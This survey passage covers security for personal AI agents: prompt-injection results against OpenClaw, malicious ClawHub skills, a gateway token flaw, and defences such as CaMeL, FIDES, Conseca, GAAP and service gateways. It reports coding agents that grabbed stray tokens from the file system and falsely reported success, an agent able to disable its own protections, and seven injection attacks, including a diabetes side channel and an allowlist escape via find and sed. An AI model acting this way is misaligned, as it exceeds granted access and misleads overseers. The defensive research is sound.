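Changing the model added 10 successful attacks, while changing the software added 34. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that KimiClaw carries out long sequences of steps more readily and restricts them less. Yet it blocked every attempt to send data out, while OpenClaw on the same model let three through. With so few cases in each category, a difference of two or three could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the totals.

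The overall rates also depend on what counts as an attack. The agents complied most often with reconnaissance requests, at rates of 50% to 100%. Many of these requests used ordinary commands that list a computer's network settings or open connections, which an owner would want the agent to run if the Wi-Fi stopped working. The more worrying results are that OpenClaw displayed a private key and an access token in full, and that it decoded disguised commands and prepared to run them.

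### Malicious skills

Attackers soon began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. Ying and colleagues describe some that contained malware and others that hid instructions for the model. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite a report in which Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills. By February OpenClaw was using VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills.

Skills are harder to scan than ordinary software because a malicious one may consist of only a few sentences of English. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which three scanners checked 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% got past the other two, and only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Some disagreement is expected because VirusTotal looks for malware, while another of the scanners, SkillSpector, looks for dangerous meaning. The figures don't measure how many of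 the flagged skills were malicious, but with so little agreement, a pass from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. OpenClaw advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can change them.

### A stolen token and a list that fell behind

Some attacks on OpenClaw did not depend on the model. The best known exploited a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. According to Ying and colleagues, when the victim clicked a malicious link, the victim's browser connected to the attacker's server and sent it the token that controls the gateway. The attacker could then use the token to run commands on the victim's computer. Early versions of OpenClaw also exempted connections from the same computer from strict login checks. This was risky because any web page open in the computer's browser could try to make such a connection.

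Other owners had left their OpenClaw control pages accessible from the public internet. According to Zheng and colleagues, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in March 2026 that hundreds of these pages exposed API keys and other credentials.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research were more concerned about a weakness that no single fix would remove. They examined OpenClaw's code from February and noted that the agent could edit its own program and settings because it had the owner's privileges. In theory, an injected instruction could make it turn off its own protections before doing the real damage. On a computer that lets the owner perform administrative tasks without a password, the agent could even change user account passwords.

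OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, confirms part of this. It describes the tool that OpenClaw's agent uses to change settings. The tool blocked changes to a list of protected settings, but the developers did not always add new settings to the list. A hijacked model could therefore change how commands ran or where credentials went. Hardy had rejected the same kind of fix for Tymshare's compiler for this reason.

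By July the developers had reversed the rule, so the agent can use the tool only for a short list of low-risk settings. This protects new settings automatically. But an agent that can run any command as the owner can presumably still edit the settings file directly.

According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an audit later in the year by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those it could act on. In some cases, a restriction on a request was lost when the agent passed the work to a later step. The auditors also stressed that when an owner withdraws access, tasks already under way must lose it too.

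### The deleted inbox

Ying and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw emptied a user's inbox, which seems to be the accident that deleted Summer Yue's data. The user had told the agent not to delete any emails. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses the older parts of a conversation that grows too long. Because the inbox was large, the harness compressed the conversation and the instruction was lost. The agent then continued the job without it.

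Nobody attacked this agent, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could have made the same mistake. If the agent's token had been limited to `gmail.readonly`, Gmail would have rejected the deletions whether or not the model remembered the user's instruction.

### Official warnings

Governments responded within months. Zheng and colleagues report that CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, issued an alert that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies from other countries later published joint guidance that listed autonomous agent frameworks among the critical attack routes for 2026. The guidance applies equally to commercial agents and OpenClaw.

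### Why people run it anyway

An agent with this much access can do useful things that a chatbot with a few connectors cannot. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks it to summarise recent conversations and draw up a to-do list. Because the agent can read several chat apps and remembers earlier sessions, it can gather the tasks from all of them, then schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages. Other owners have it compile a daily briefing from more than 100 news sources or turn recordings of meetings into task lists. Owners do not have to wait for Google or an airline to build an interface for any of this.

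Owners also keep more control than they would with a hosted assistant. The memory, chat records and settings are files on their own computer, which they can read, edit or delete. They can choose the model and change it later. Anyone can inspect the code, which is how outside researchers found so many of its faults. But unless the model also runs on the owner's computer, the company that provides it receives whatever OpenClaw puts into its input. Ying and colleagues also criticise the belief that software is safe because it runs locally, since a hijacked agent on a home computer may have access to everything its owner has stored there.

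The developers have tightened some defaults over the year but left the most permissive ones in place:

| Default | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the gateway from the same computer | Exempt from strict login checks in early versions | Login required (July) |
| Direct messages from strangers | Pairing code | Pairing code on most chat apps (October) |
| Settings the agent can change with its own tool | All except a list of protected ones | Only a short list of low-risk ones (July) |
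| Running commands on the owner's computer | No approval needed (April) | No approval needed (July) |
| Sandbox for the owner's main session | Off (February) | Off (July) |

The default in the fourth row may have become looser. In April, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands without approval as "now the default", which suggests that earlier releases were stricter. The October version of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative, but its examples are only about who can reach the agent.

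Owners can restrict the agent much further. OpenClaw publishes a configuration that forbids commands and limits the agent mostly to messaging. Owners can instead require approval for every command, or only for commands not on a permitted list.

Lists of approved commands need care. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested a company's bug-fixing assistant that could run only approved commands, but these included `find` and `sed`, two common tools that can start other programs. The researchers used them to run any command they wanted. OpenClaw has an optional setting that guards against a similar trick by requiring approval when a permitted language such as Python receives code directly in the command. The bug-fixing assistant's developers counted a user assigning it a bug report as approval of everything it then did, but an attacker could hide instructions in the report where the user wouldn't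 see them.

Turning on the sandbox limits the damage that commands and scripts can do. By default, they run there without a network connection and can't see the owner's files. The address-lookup skill could then delete only the sandbox's own workspace, but it would also stop working because it needs the network to look up addresses. The sandbox doesn't protect against a false memory about refunds if the agent can still use Stripe.

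NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a compromise that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that can connect only to listed addresses. The sandbox blocks other connections until the owner approves them, and the agent can write files in only two folders. For the flight check-in, the owner could list the airline and the mail provider, so that a planted email could no longer make the agent send the passport number to an unknown website. But the agent could still email the number to anyone, because the mail provider must be listed for the agent to send the friend the confirmation.

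## Controlling what an agent may disclose (2025–2026)

A list of permitted addresses limits where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. One way to close this gap is to give the agent less data. Another is to let it use the data but track each item, and to check before every outgoing message whether the recipient may have the items it contains.

### How much data an assistant needs

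Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, tested how well an assistant can plan a trip when it knows more or less about the traveller. Puda is a personal data store that collects its data through the user's web browser. An extension records the address, title and content of every page the user visits, and a small language model summarises each page and extracts keywords. The user can then give an outside assistant one of three versions of this record:

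- The browsing history lists the pages with their addresses, titles and summaries.
- The keywords leave out the pages but may still include a town or an illness.
- The categories come from a fixed list of interests, so the assistant never receives a name or phrase that isn't on the list.

For the test, eight people role-played 20 invented residents of Japan with interests such as golf, camping or K-pop, producing a history of 50 to 110 pages for each persona. An assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested destinations and sights. The same model then scored the suggestions from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the persona's tastes, whether they offered anything new and whether the reasons given were valid.

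| What the assistant received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 2.28 |
| Profile (name, age, date of birth, gender, address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords, at the best setting | 4.27 |
| Profile and browsing history with short summaries | 4.27 |
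| Profile and browsing history with long summaries | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the narrowest categories scored 97.2% as high as the fullest history. This slightly overstates the categories' benefit, because the profile alone scored 76% as high. The categories provide about 88% of the improvement that the fullest history brings over the profile, with much less disclosure.

The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. The judging model was given the full history, which probably favoured plans that drew on it, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of eight human raters (0.45 to 0.53). The prototype also fell short of the design. It lacked the part that controls access and used a cloud model from OpenAI to choose the categories. With a real user, OpenAI would therefore have received page summaries and keywords even if the user shared only categories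 with the assistant.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, instead gave the assistant more personal data. They argue that only users can combine their records from competing companies, since Amazon and Google have no reason to share. In their May study, 15 participants downloaded their own data from services including Amazon, Google and X, removed identifying details and gave it to agents built on Claude Code.

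In the first test, the agent ranked a list that mixed the participant's actual purchases from the following three months with 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, at least one real purchase appeared in the top five 86.6% of the time. Adding Google searches and YouTube activity raised this to 90.0%. The researchers left out Google data from the week before each purchase period so that the agent couldn't look up what the person had just been shopping for.

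In the second test, participants judged YouTube recommendations without knowing what data the agent had used. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos when the agent had only their YouTube history and 61.6% when it also had their searches, shopping and posts. Most of the gain came from suggestions outside their usual viewing, where the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

More data helps, at least for recommendations, but the gains are modest and the study is small. The researchers also acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether the gains come from using data from other platforms or simply from having more data. An AI company that receives all these records knows more about the person than Amazon or Google did separately. Wang, Lin and colleagues expect models that run on people's own devices to solve this eventually.

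An assistant can make recommendations from a general description of a user, but it needs the exact passport number to check them in for a flight, so disclosure controls have to apply to the number itself.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control, which computer scientists have worked on since the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label for agents. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source.

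When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. Suppose Maria and her airline may read her passport number, and Maria and her friend Anna may read her packing list. Only Maria may then read a note that contains both:

```
readers(note) = readers(passport number) ∩ readers(packing list)
              = {Maria, airline} ∩ {Maria, Anna}
              = {Maria}
```

Integrity works in a similar way, in that a single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

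Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. An agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.

In ordinary code, one can usually trace which inputs affected which output. This is difficult with a language model because any word in its input might influence any word it produces. The safe assumption is that the output depends on the entire input, so once the model has read one email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, including what the user asked it to do.

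Costa and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o. Enforcing the rules on an ordinary agent cut its success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks. The rates fell even though nobody was attacking the agent, because it had read data that somebody could have tampered with.

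### Three designs from 2025

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the model write its plan before any untrusted text arrives. It extends a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model sees the user's request and plans the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but can't call tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the original pattern. A planted email couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the friend's. In CaMeL, the privileged model therefore writes the plan as code, which runs in a special interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and that a policy checks these tags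 at each tool call. A plan for the flight might look like this:

```
email     = search_mail("flight booking")
reference = ask_quarantined_model("Find the booking reference", email)
check_in(reference, passport_number)
```

A stranger's email could corrupt `reference`, but the agent would still do nothing except search, extract and check in.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it under a name such as `#read_emails_0` and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The answer can only be "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for an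 attack. If the model reads the stored text directly, the conversation takes on the text's label, and the policy may block later actions.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and doesn't modify the agent itself. The policy-writing model sees only the user's request and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and file names. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, so injected text can't override the check. In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. Because Conseca checks actions and doesn't track where data came from, it is better described as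 related to information flow control than as an example of it.

### What these checks catch and what they cost

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed only 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the type of task, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent. The gap narrowed with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, because it was better at working with text hidden from it.

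Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agent, because the benchmark counts a blocked action as a failure, whereas a real product would ask the user. They argue that it is more useful to measure how often the agent has to ask. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model which policies apply, so that the model can plan around them, and by letting the user vouch for a piece of text once. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email instead of approving each job separately, though this also approves any instruction planted in the email. Prudentia cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

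Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on one model and 34 on the other. With the checks on, it completed 18 on both. Only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none succeeded with them on. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the checks stopped only the last few while cutting completed runs by almost half. The checks might be more worthwhile against attackers who know about CaMeL and target the values the quarantined model returns. AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL and don't do this systematically.

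Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one, a flag called `rich` starts as true, and the code changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when secret data causes a change to it. If the balance is high, the code never changes `rich`, so the flag stays public and the agent can send an email that depends on it. The recipient then learns that the balance is high. Researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades, which suggests that the tracking is easy to get wrong.

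Their own system comes with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. Randori, the agent they built on it, kept its checks on throughout and completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. It could do this partly because the planning model can declare, before reading anything, that a particular file may influence a particular action. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had rewritten the file.

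No label can prevent that attack without also preventing the task, because the agent was following the instructions in the file, as the user had asked. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and excludes it from the attacks the system is meant to stop.

Conseca has had less testing. Tsai and Bagdasarian tried it on 20 tasks, and the agent completed 12 on average, compared with 14 without any policy. They also planted an email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent forwarded them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, in which case forwarding them was arguably correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the design for assuming that the model writing the policies is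 safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that a policy is only as good as how well the model infers what the user wants.

Systems that rely on labels, such as CaMeL and FIDES, also need to keep them when agents work together. If one agent summarises an email for another and the label is lost, the untrusted text can't be distinguished from an instruction written by the first agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that labels travel with the values from one agent to the next.

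### How GAAP works

The flight example comes from GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system by Stanley and colleagues. GAAP limits which data each outside party can receive, whereas MiniScope, described earlier, limits which kinds of operation an agent can perform. Lillian Tsai, one of GAAP's developers, also worked on Conseca.

GAAP makes more pessimistic assumptions than the 2025 designs. CaMeL, FIDES and Conseca each trust the user's request and at least one model. GAAP assumes that an attacker may control everything the model produces and see everything it reads. It also treats the model's provider as an outside party and needs permission to show it private data. Because GAAP treats nothing as trusted, nobody has to decide which emails or websites to trust, and its labels record only which private data a value may contain.

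As in CaMeL, the model writes a plan and GAAP's interpreter carries it out. The planning language is deliberately small. Each numbered instruction either calls a tool or chooses which instruction comes next, and it refers to earlier results by number, so the interpreter can work out exactly which data goes into each call. Stanley and colleagues also tried having the model write its plans in ordinary Python. That version completed fewer tasks and took twice as long, and existing tools couldn't fully track data through Python.

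In GAAP, unlike in CaMeL, a plan can also end by returning chosen results to the model, which then writes another plan. GAAP first checks that the user permits the model's provider to see those results. It then applies the results' labels to every call in the new plan, because the model might have copied the data anywhere in that plan.

Four components support the interpreter. The first is a private data store, which holds items such as a date of birth or passport number under plain names. The model is given the names but not the values. When a plan requests "passport number", the interpreter fetches the value and labels it with that name. If an item is missing, GAAP prompts the user for it, or optionally searches the user's files and has the user confirm what it found.

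The permissions database records the user's decisions. Each entry lists one item, one outside party, and either "allow" or "deny". The database starts empty, and GAAP adds entries as questions come up. The user can also allow a disclosure just once, or change an entry later.

Tool annotations describe who receives the data in a call and what the call may return. GAAP needs them because saving a file and emailing it disclose it to different parties. With annotations, GAAP can request the user's permission to share `feedback.txt` with one address, rather than the whole file system with everyone the email server can reach. Stanley and colleagues say annotating a server takes minutes, and they hope volunteers will maintain a public library of annotations.

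The disclosure log records every item GAAP has let through, with the recipient and the time. It persists from one task to the next, so if the agent gave a company some data last month, GAAP can account for the possibility that the company will send it back today. Cloudflare OS also records what an agent has read.

### Checking in with GAAP

Suppose Maria wants to check in and has already stored her passport number and date of birth.

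1. She types "Check me in for tomorrow's flight", without any private details.
2. The model writes a plan that finds the booking email, extracts the reference, looks up the two stored items and calls the airline's check-in tool.
3. GAAP runs the plan. If a quarantined model has to read the email to find the reference, GAAP first makes sure that Maria permits this.
4. At the check-in call, GAAP finds no entry about the airline, so it asks Maria whether the airline may have her passport number and date of birth, along with the details from the email. She agrees, and GAAP saves her answers.
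5. GAAP makes the call and notes in the disclosure log that the airline now has these items.

Later, Maria asks the assistant to email the confirmation to Anna.

6. The new plan fetches the confirmation from the airline. GAAP looks in the log, sees what the airline has received and labels the confirmation with all of it, including "passport number".
7. The plan tries to email the confirmation to Anna. The database says that the airline may have the passport number, but it has no entry for Anna.
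8. GAAP pauses and asks Maria whether Anna may have her passport number. If she refuses, GAAP blocks the email.

GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing the number because the airline has the number and could have included it. GAAP doesn't read the confirmation to do this, so the label remains even if the airline prints the number in an unusual format or inside a picture, where a program searching for nine digits would miss it.

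The drawback is that Maria gets the same question even when the confirmation contains only her name and seat. An annotation stating that the airline's confirmations never include passport numbers can prevent this. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose replies repeat the dishes a customer ordered but never the customer's password. Without such an annotation, GAAP assumes that anything the restaurant received may appear in its replies.

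The log covers only data that went through GAAP. If Maria had typed her passport number into the airline's website herself, GAAP would still ask her before emailing the confirmation, but it could describe the contents only as data from the airline. Maria would have to realize on her own that the email might include her passport number.

### Seven attacks

Stanley and colleagues collected 20 tasks, such as ordering food, filling in part of a tax form and emailing a packing list, and gave the agent 48 tools on ten MCP servers. They then tried seven attacks on every task. Some attacks could work only on certain tasks. For example, one hidden in a list of discounts could work only when the agent was shopping.

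| Where the attacker's text was | What it told the agent to do | Tasks it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| In a file, as a false error message | Email a list of all the user's files to an outsider | 55% |
| In a file, imitating messages from the user | Email a private plan to an outsider | 55% |
| In a list of discounts | Email the user's username to get a discount | 10% |
| In a file | Call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not | 55% |
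| In the earlier chat | Put the user's Social Security number in every email | 45% |
| In the earlier chat | Add the user's phone number to every tool call | 90% |
| In the earlier chat | Use the Social Security number wherever a task needs the phone number | 10% |

None of the seven succeeded on any task against GAAP, though all of them succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Five succeeded on some tasks against Conseca, and five did when a second language model judged each tool call.

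The diabetes attack is the most subtle. The agent never sends the word "diabetes" to anyone, and each tool call looks harmless, but an attacker who can see which tool the agent called learns whether the user has diabetes. FIDES isn't designed to stop leaks of this kind, because its developers thought a strict rule against them would make agents nearly useless. GAAP labels every instruction that depends on the choice of tool with the data used to make that choice, so calling either tool requires permission to disclose the diagnosis. If GAAP blocks a call, the error message gets the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from the refusal.

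The last attack fails because GAAP checks the Social Security number under its real name from the store, even if the plan treats it as a phone number.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Conseca. Three of the attacks put their text in the earlier chat, where it looks like the user wrote it, and Conseca is explicitly designed to trust user input. But attacks hidden in files also got past Conseca, and it is supposed to stop those. The privacy test excluded CaMeL because it would have needed the private data in the prompt and all the permissions in advance.

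Stanley and colleagues also designed the test themselves. They had some reason to, since existing benchmarks put private data in the prompt and don't specify who may receive which data. But their seven attacks are unlikely to exploit a weakness that they overlooked when they built the system. GAAP's guarantee comes from its design, so it could fail because of a mistake in the interpreter or a case that nobody considered, like the untouched flag in CaMeL. GAAP's code is public, and having outsiders search it for flaws would be more useful than adding another 20 tasks to the test.

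### Task success, questions, cost and time

On those 20 tasks, the agent failed two more with GAAP than without it. With GAAP, it did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent has to react to surprises. CaMeL did worse than GAAP on AgentDojo, and AgentDyn's developers reported that CaMeL completed none of their tasks. For these two benchmarks, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every request, so the results show how much planning in advance reduces performance but not the effect of refusals.

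Some failures occurred because the model had to write instructions too early. In one task, the plan instructed the quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a TechServices password. It found one from a suspicious AOL address, and the rest of the plan used that email without checking it. In another, the plan said never to repeat a purchase, but the shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt. Stanley and colleagues attribute failures in about 4% of all tasks to GAAP's structure.

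Across the 20 tasks and 80 variations written by a language model, GAAP interrupted the user with an average of 1.5 questions per task. Without the permissions database, which lets it reuse earlier answers, the average was 3.8. One early task needed 57 questions without the database and seven with it.

Almost half of the 1.5 questions per task were about showing data to the company behind the model. A user who fully trusted that company, or ran a model at home, would get about 0.8 questions per task.

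The average number of questions probably depends a lot on the user's habits. Eighty of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so the same data and recipients kept coming up. Someone who deals with a new hotel, clinic or shop every day would see more questions than someone who mostly emails the same five people. Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task because it let the agent decide for itself that many disclosures were fine.

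GAAP is also slower and more expensive:

| AgentDojo and AgentDyn together (157 tasks) | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Cost per task | About $0.18 | About $0.51 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

The total cost is 2.9 times as high, mainly because the model generates almost ten times as much text. It has to plan for several possible outcomes, only one of which happens, and may then have to plan again. An extra 33 cents seems cheap for protecting a passport number, but three minutes is harder to accept for a quick question about tomorrow's meetings. GAAP also has a chat mode that answers directly when a request needs no tools or private data, but the times in the table don't include it.

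### What GAAP can't prevent

GAAP doesn't protect integrity, so a planted email could still make the agent delete Maria's booking. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system such as CaMeL that also protects the agent's decisions, but they haven't tested this.

The protection also depends on correct annotations. If the airline's confirmations are wrongly annotated as never containing passport numbers, GAAP drops the label and the number goes to Anna without GAAP asking first. Even a reasonable annotation can be incomplete. The published example for sending email lists only the recipient as the outside party, so GAAP asks about Anna but not about the email provider, which also receives the message.

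GAAP treats the user's request as public and passes it straight to the model, so users have to keep private data out of it. Stanley and colleagues advise asking "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" instead of "As a 20-year-old, am I eligible to vote?" Users probably won't do this consistently. The researchers also suggest a filter to remove private details from requests, but GAAP would then depend on the filter working correctly.

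The labels are precise only for items in the private data store. Data from elsewhere is labeled with the name of its source. If Maria's passport number is in an old email from a travel agent, GAAP may prompt her to decide whether the airline can have the contents of that email, and she has to remember what else it contains.

Permissions don't record a purpose, either. Once Maria lets the airline have her passport number, GAAP will let the agent send it to the airline again next year, for a different reason or because of an injected instruction. She could choose "just once" every time, but without saved permissions she would have to answer many more questions.

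Finally, GAAP's protection depends on the user's decisions, and people don't always judge such requests well. If Maria clicks "allow" at the prompt about Anna, Anna gets the passport number, even though GAAP's guarantee still holds. At 1.5 questions per task, someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would face about 30 such decisions daily, at least at first.

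## Gateways between agents, models and services (2026)

GAAP is an unusually strict gateway because every tool call has to pass through its interpreter. The gateways that companies and hobbyists use in 2026 are simpler and generally control operations or whole data sources, not single items such as a passport number. A gateway's position between agents, models and services largely determines what it can control.

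### Where a gateway can stand

```
agent -- prompts ------------> [model gateway]   --> language model
agent -- tool calls ---------> [service gateway] --> mail, calendar, files
agent -- other web traffic --> [exit gateway]    --> the internet
```

A model gateway sits between the harness and the company that runs the model. Companies often want one to control spending. Cloudflare, which sells a model gateway called AI Gateway, says it repeatedly heard from customers whose engineers all shared one API key, so nobody could explain the monthly invoice. An intern might have used an expensive model to sort email, or a runaway automated job might have consumed 50 million tokens in a weekend. A model gateway can attribute each request to a person, enforce a budget and send easy tasks to a cheaper model.

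A model gateway also receives everything the harness puts into the model's input, including the user's emails and documents. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a feature that groups conversations by task and suggests where a cheaper model would do, which requires analysing what people use the model for. The gateway could refuse a prompt that contains a passport number. But if the model writes a program and the harness runs it, the program's web requests don't pass through the gateway.

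A service gateway sits between an agent and an account, such as a mailbox or calendar. It can distinguish between operations on the account, so it can let an agent read one calendar but not another, or refuse all deletions. It usually also holds the account's credential. It cannot control what the agent does elsewhere.

An exit gateway handles the traffic leaving a computer or a company's network. Muse's Sentinel and NemoClaw's list of permitted addresses both apply to this traffic. The simplest exit gateways check only the destination. Those that decrypt the traffic can also check MCP tool names, arguments and results, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* explains. Cloudflare considers the arguments the sensitive part because they can include source code or customer records. If the agent clicks through an ordinary website instead of using MCP,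 the gateway has no tool names to check.

| Gateway | What passes through it | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, documents in the model's input, replies | Unapproved models, overspending, prompts with forbidden content | Requests from programs the agent runs |
| Service | Operations on an account and the records they return | Deletions, reads outside one folder, unapproved messages | Anything the agent does outside that account |
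| Exit | Traffic leaving the computer or network | Connections to unlisted destinations | Misuse of a permitted destination |

Companies can combine gateways for models and tools. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace* uses AI Gateway for models and "MCP server portals" for tools. A portal doesn't protect anything if agents can bypass it, so Cloudflare's exit gateway can now recognise MCP traffic, a feature still in beta. A company can use this to block all MCP requests that don't come through an approved portal, such as those from an assistant that an employee has connected directly to an outside server. The rule wouldn't catch an agent that uses a service's website or ordinary API, because neither produces MCP traffic.

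### agentgate's approval queue

*agentgate*, by a developer named monteslu, is a very simple service gateway. It covers nine services, including GitHub, Google Calendar, Reddit and the fitness tracker Fitbit. The agent can read from them immediately, but a person must approve any changes it makes.

To add a calendar event, for example, the agent submits the exact request with a comment explaining the reason. Both appear on a password-protected page, where the owner approves or rejects the request. If the owner approves it, agentgate carries it out with the owner's credential and can notify the agent. The agent can't approve its own requests, and agentgate blocks private messages on the social networks altogether.

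agentgate doesn't support email, but a queue like this in front of a mailbox would have prevented the accident in which OpenClaw emptied its owner's inbox, because the deletions would have waited for approval.

The queue does much less to prevent leaks. In the version from early 2026, monteslu still listed giving each agent access to different services and restricting individual operations, including reads, as work to do. Until these are added, a hijacked agent can read the owner's heart rate and entire calendar without approval. It can't post them on Reddit without approval, but an OpenClaw agent with its own web access can send them to another website without going through agentgate.

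The agent also writes the comment that the owner reads. A hijacked agent could attach a harmless-sounding explanation to a harmful request, so the owner has to check the request itself, which is a web address and a block of data.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

monteslu warns owners not to run agentgate on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can read local files might open agentgate's database directly and bypass the queue.

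Engineers at Sierra, which builds AI agents for other businesses, saw something similar while testing their own gateway. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* recounts that when the login was broken, a coding agent would find a working token in the file system or a local database and use it. When the gateway didn't follow the MCP standard properly, agents sent the requests manually with another program and still reported success. The agents were trying to finish the task with whatever access they had, and nobody had attacked them. The engineers switched to ordinary chat assistants for the final tests because those couldn't use such workarounds.

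A gateway can avoid this by adding the credential only after a request has left the agent's environment, as Deno Sandbox does. *Network access with fetch*, the documentation of a small project that runs JavaScript for agents, describes another version where the server running the code adds the API key to the request's headers. If the service uses OAuth, the server also obtains the access token.

But in this project, if the code sets the same header itself, the code's value is used. This prevents the server from silently overriding a developer's choice. It also means that an injected instruction could make the code use the attacker's own key for an approved service and upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. An exit gateway that checks only destinations would allow the upload.

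The agent also needs a way to identify itself to the gateway. Clawvisor is a gateway for Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive, contacts and other personal services that keeps all their credentials away from the agent. ClawHub's *Clawvisor Skill* warns that the agent's Clawvisor token opens every service the owner has activated there. Someone who stole the token would still face Clawvisor's restrictions, unlike someone who stole the Gmail password. The page recommends a dedicated token covering only the services the agent needs.

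### Sierra's gateway

Sierra's gateway began in the spring of 2026 with a single tool that told users who they were logged in as. About one and a half engineers built it. By the summer it connected 45 services, and 89% of Sierra's employees used it every week.

The hardest problem was keeping customers' data apart. Sierra's engineers work for many customers, and a coding agent might copy one customer's internal procedures into another customer's product to save time. Sierra's production systems separate customers strictly, but its Slack channels and internal documents don't. The gateway therefore examines each tool's response in stages:

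1. Ordinary code lists the customers that the data might be about.
2. A fast language model shortens the list.
3. A slower model decides which customer the data concerns, if any, and how sensitive it is.

The gateway blocks an agent from reading sensitive data about more than one customer in the same session. Some blocks are mistakes, and some employees have good reasons to compare customers, such as investigating an outage. Employees can approve the access themselves, but only by a deliberate action outside the agent's session, so that a hijacked agent can't supply the approval. The gateway logs each approval.

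Sierra approved the gateway for everyone only after this system was in place. The share of the company using it weekly went from 12% to 54% within a week.

persistent.info gives no figures for how often the gateway mislabels data, and reports no tests against attackers. Labelling by content lets the gateway handle a Slack channel that mentions five customers, which a label on the whole channel couldn't do. But the labels are a model's judgement, and a document could contain text written to mislead it.

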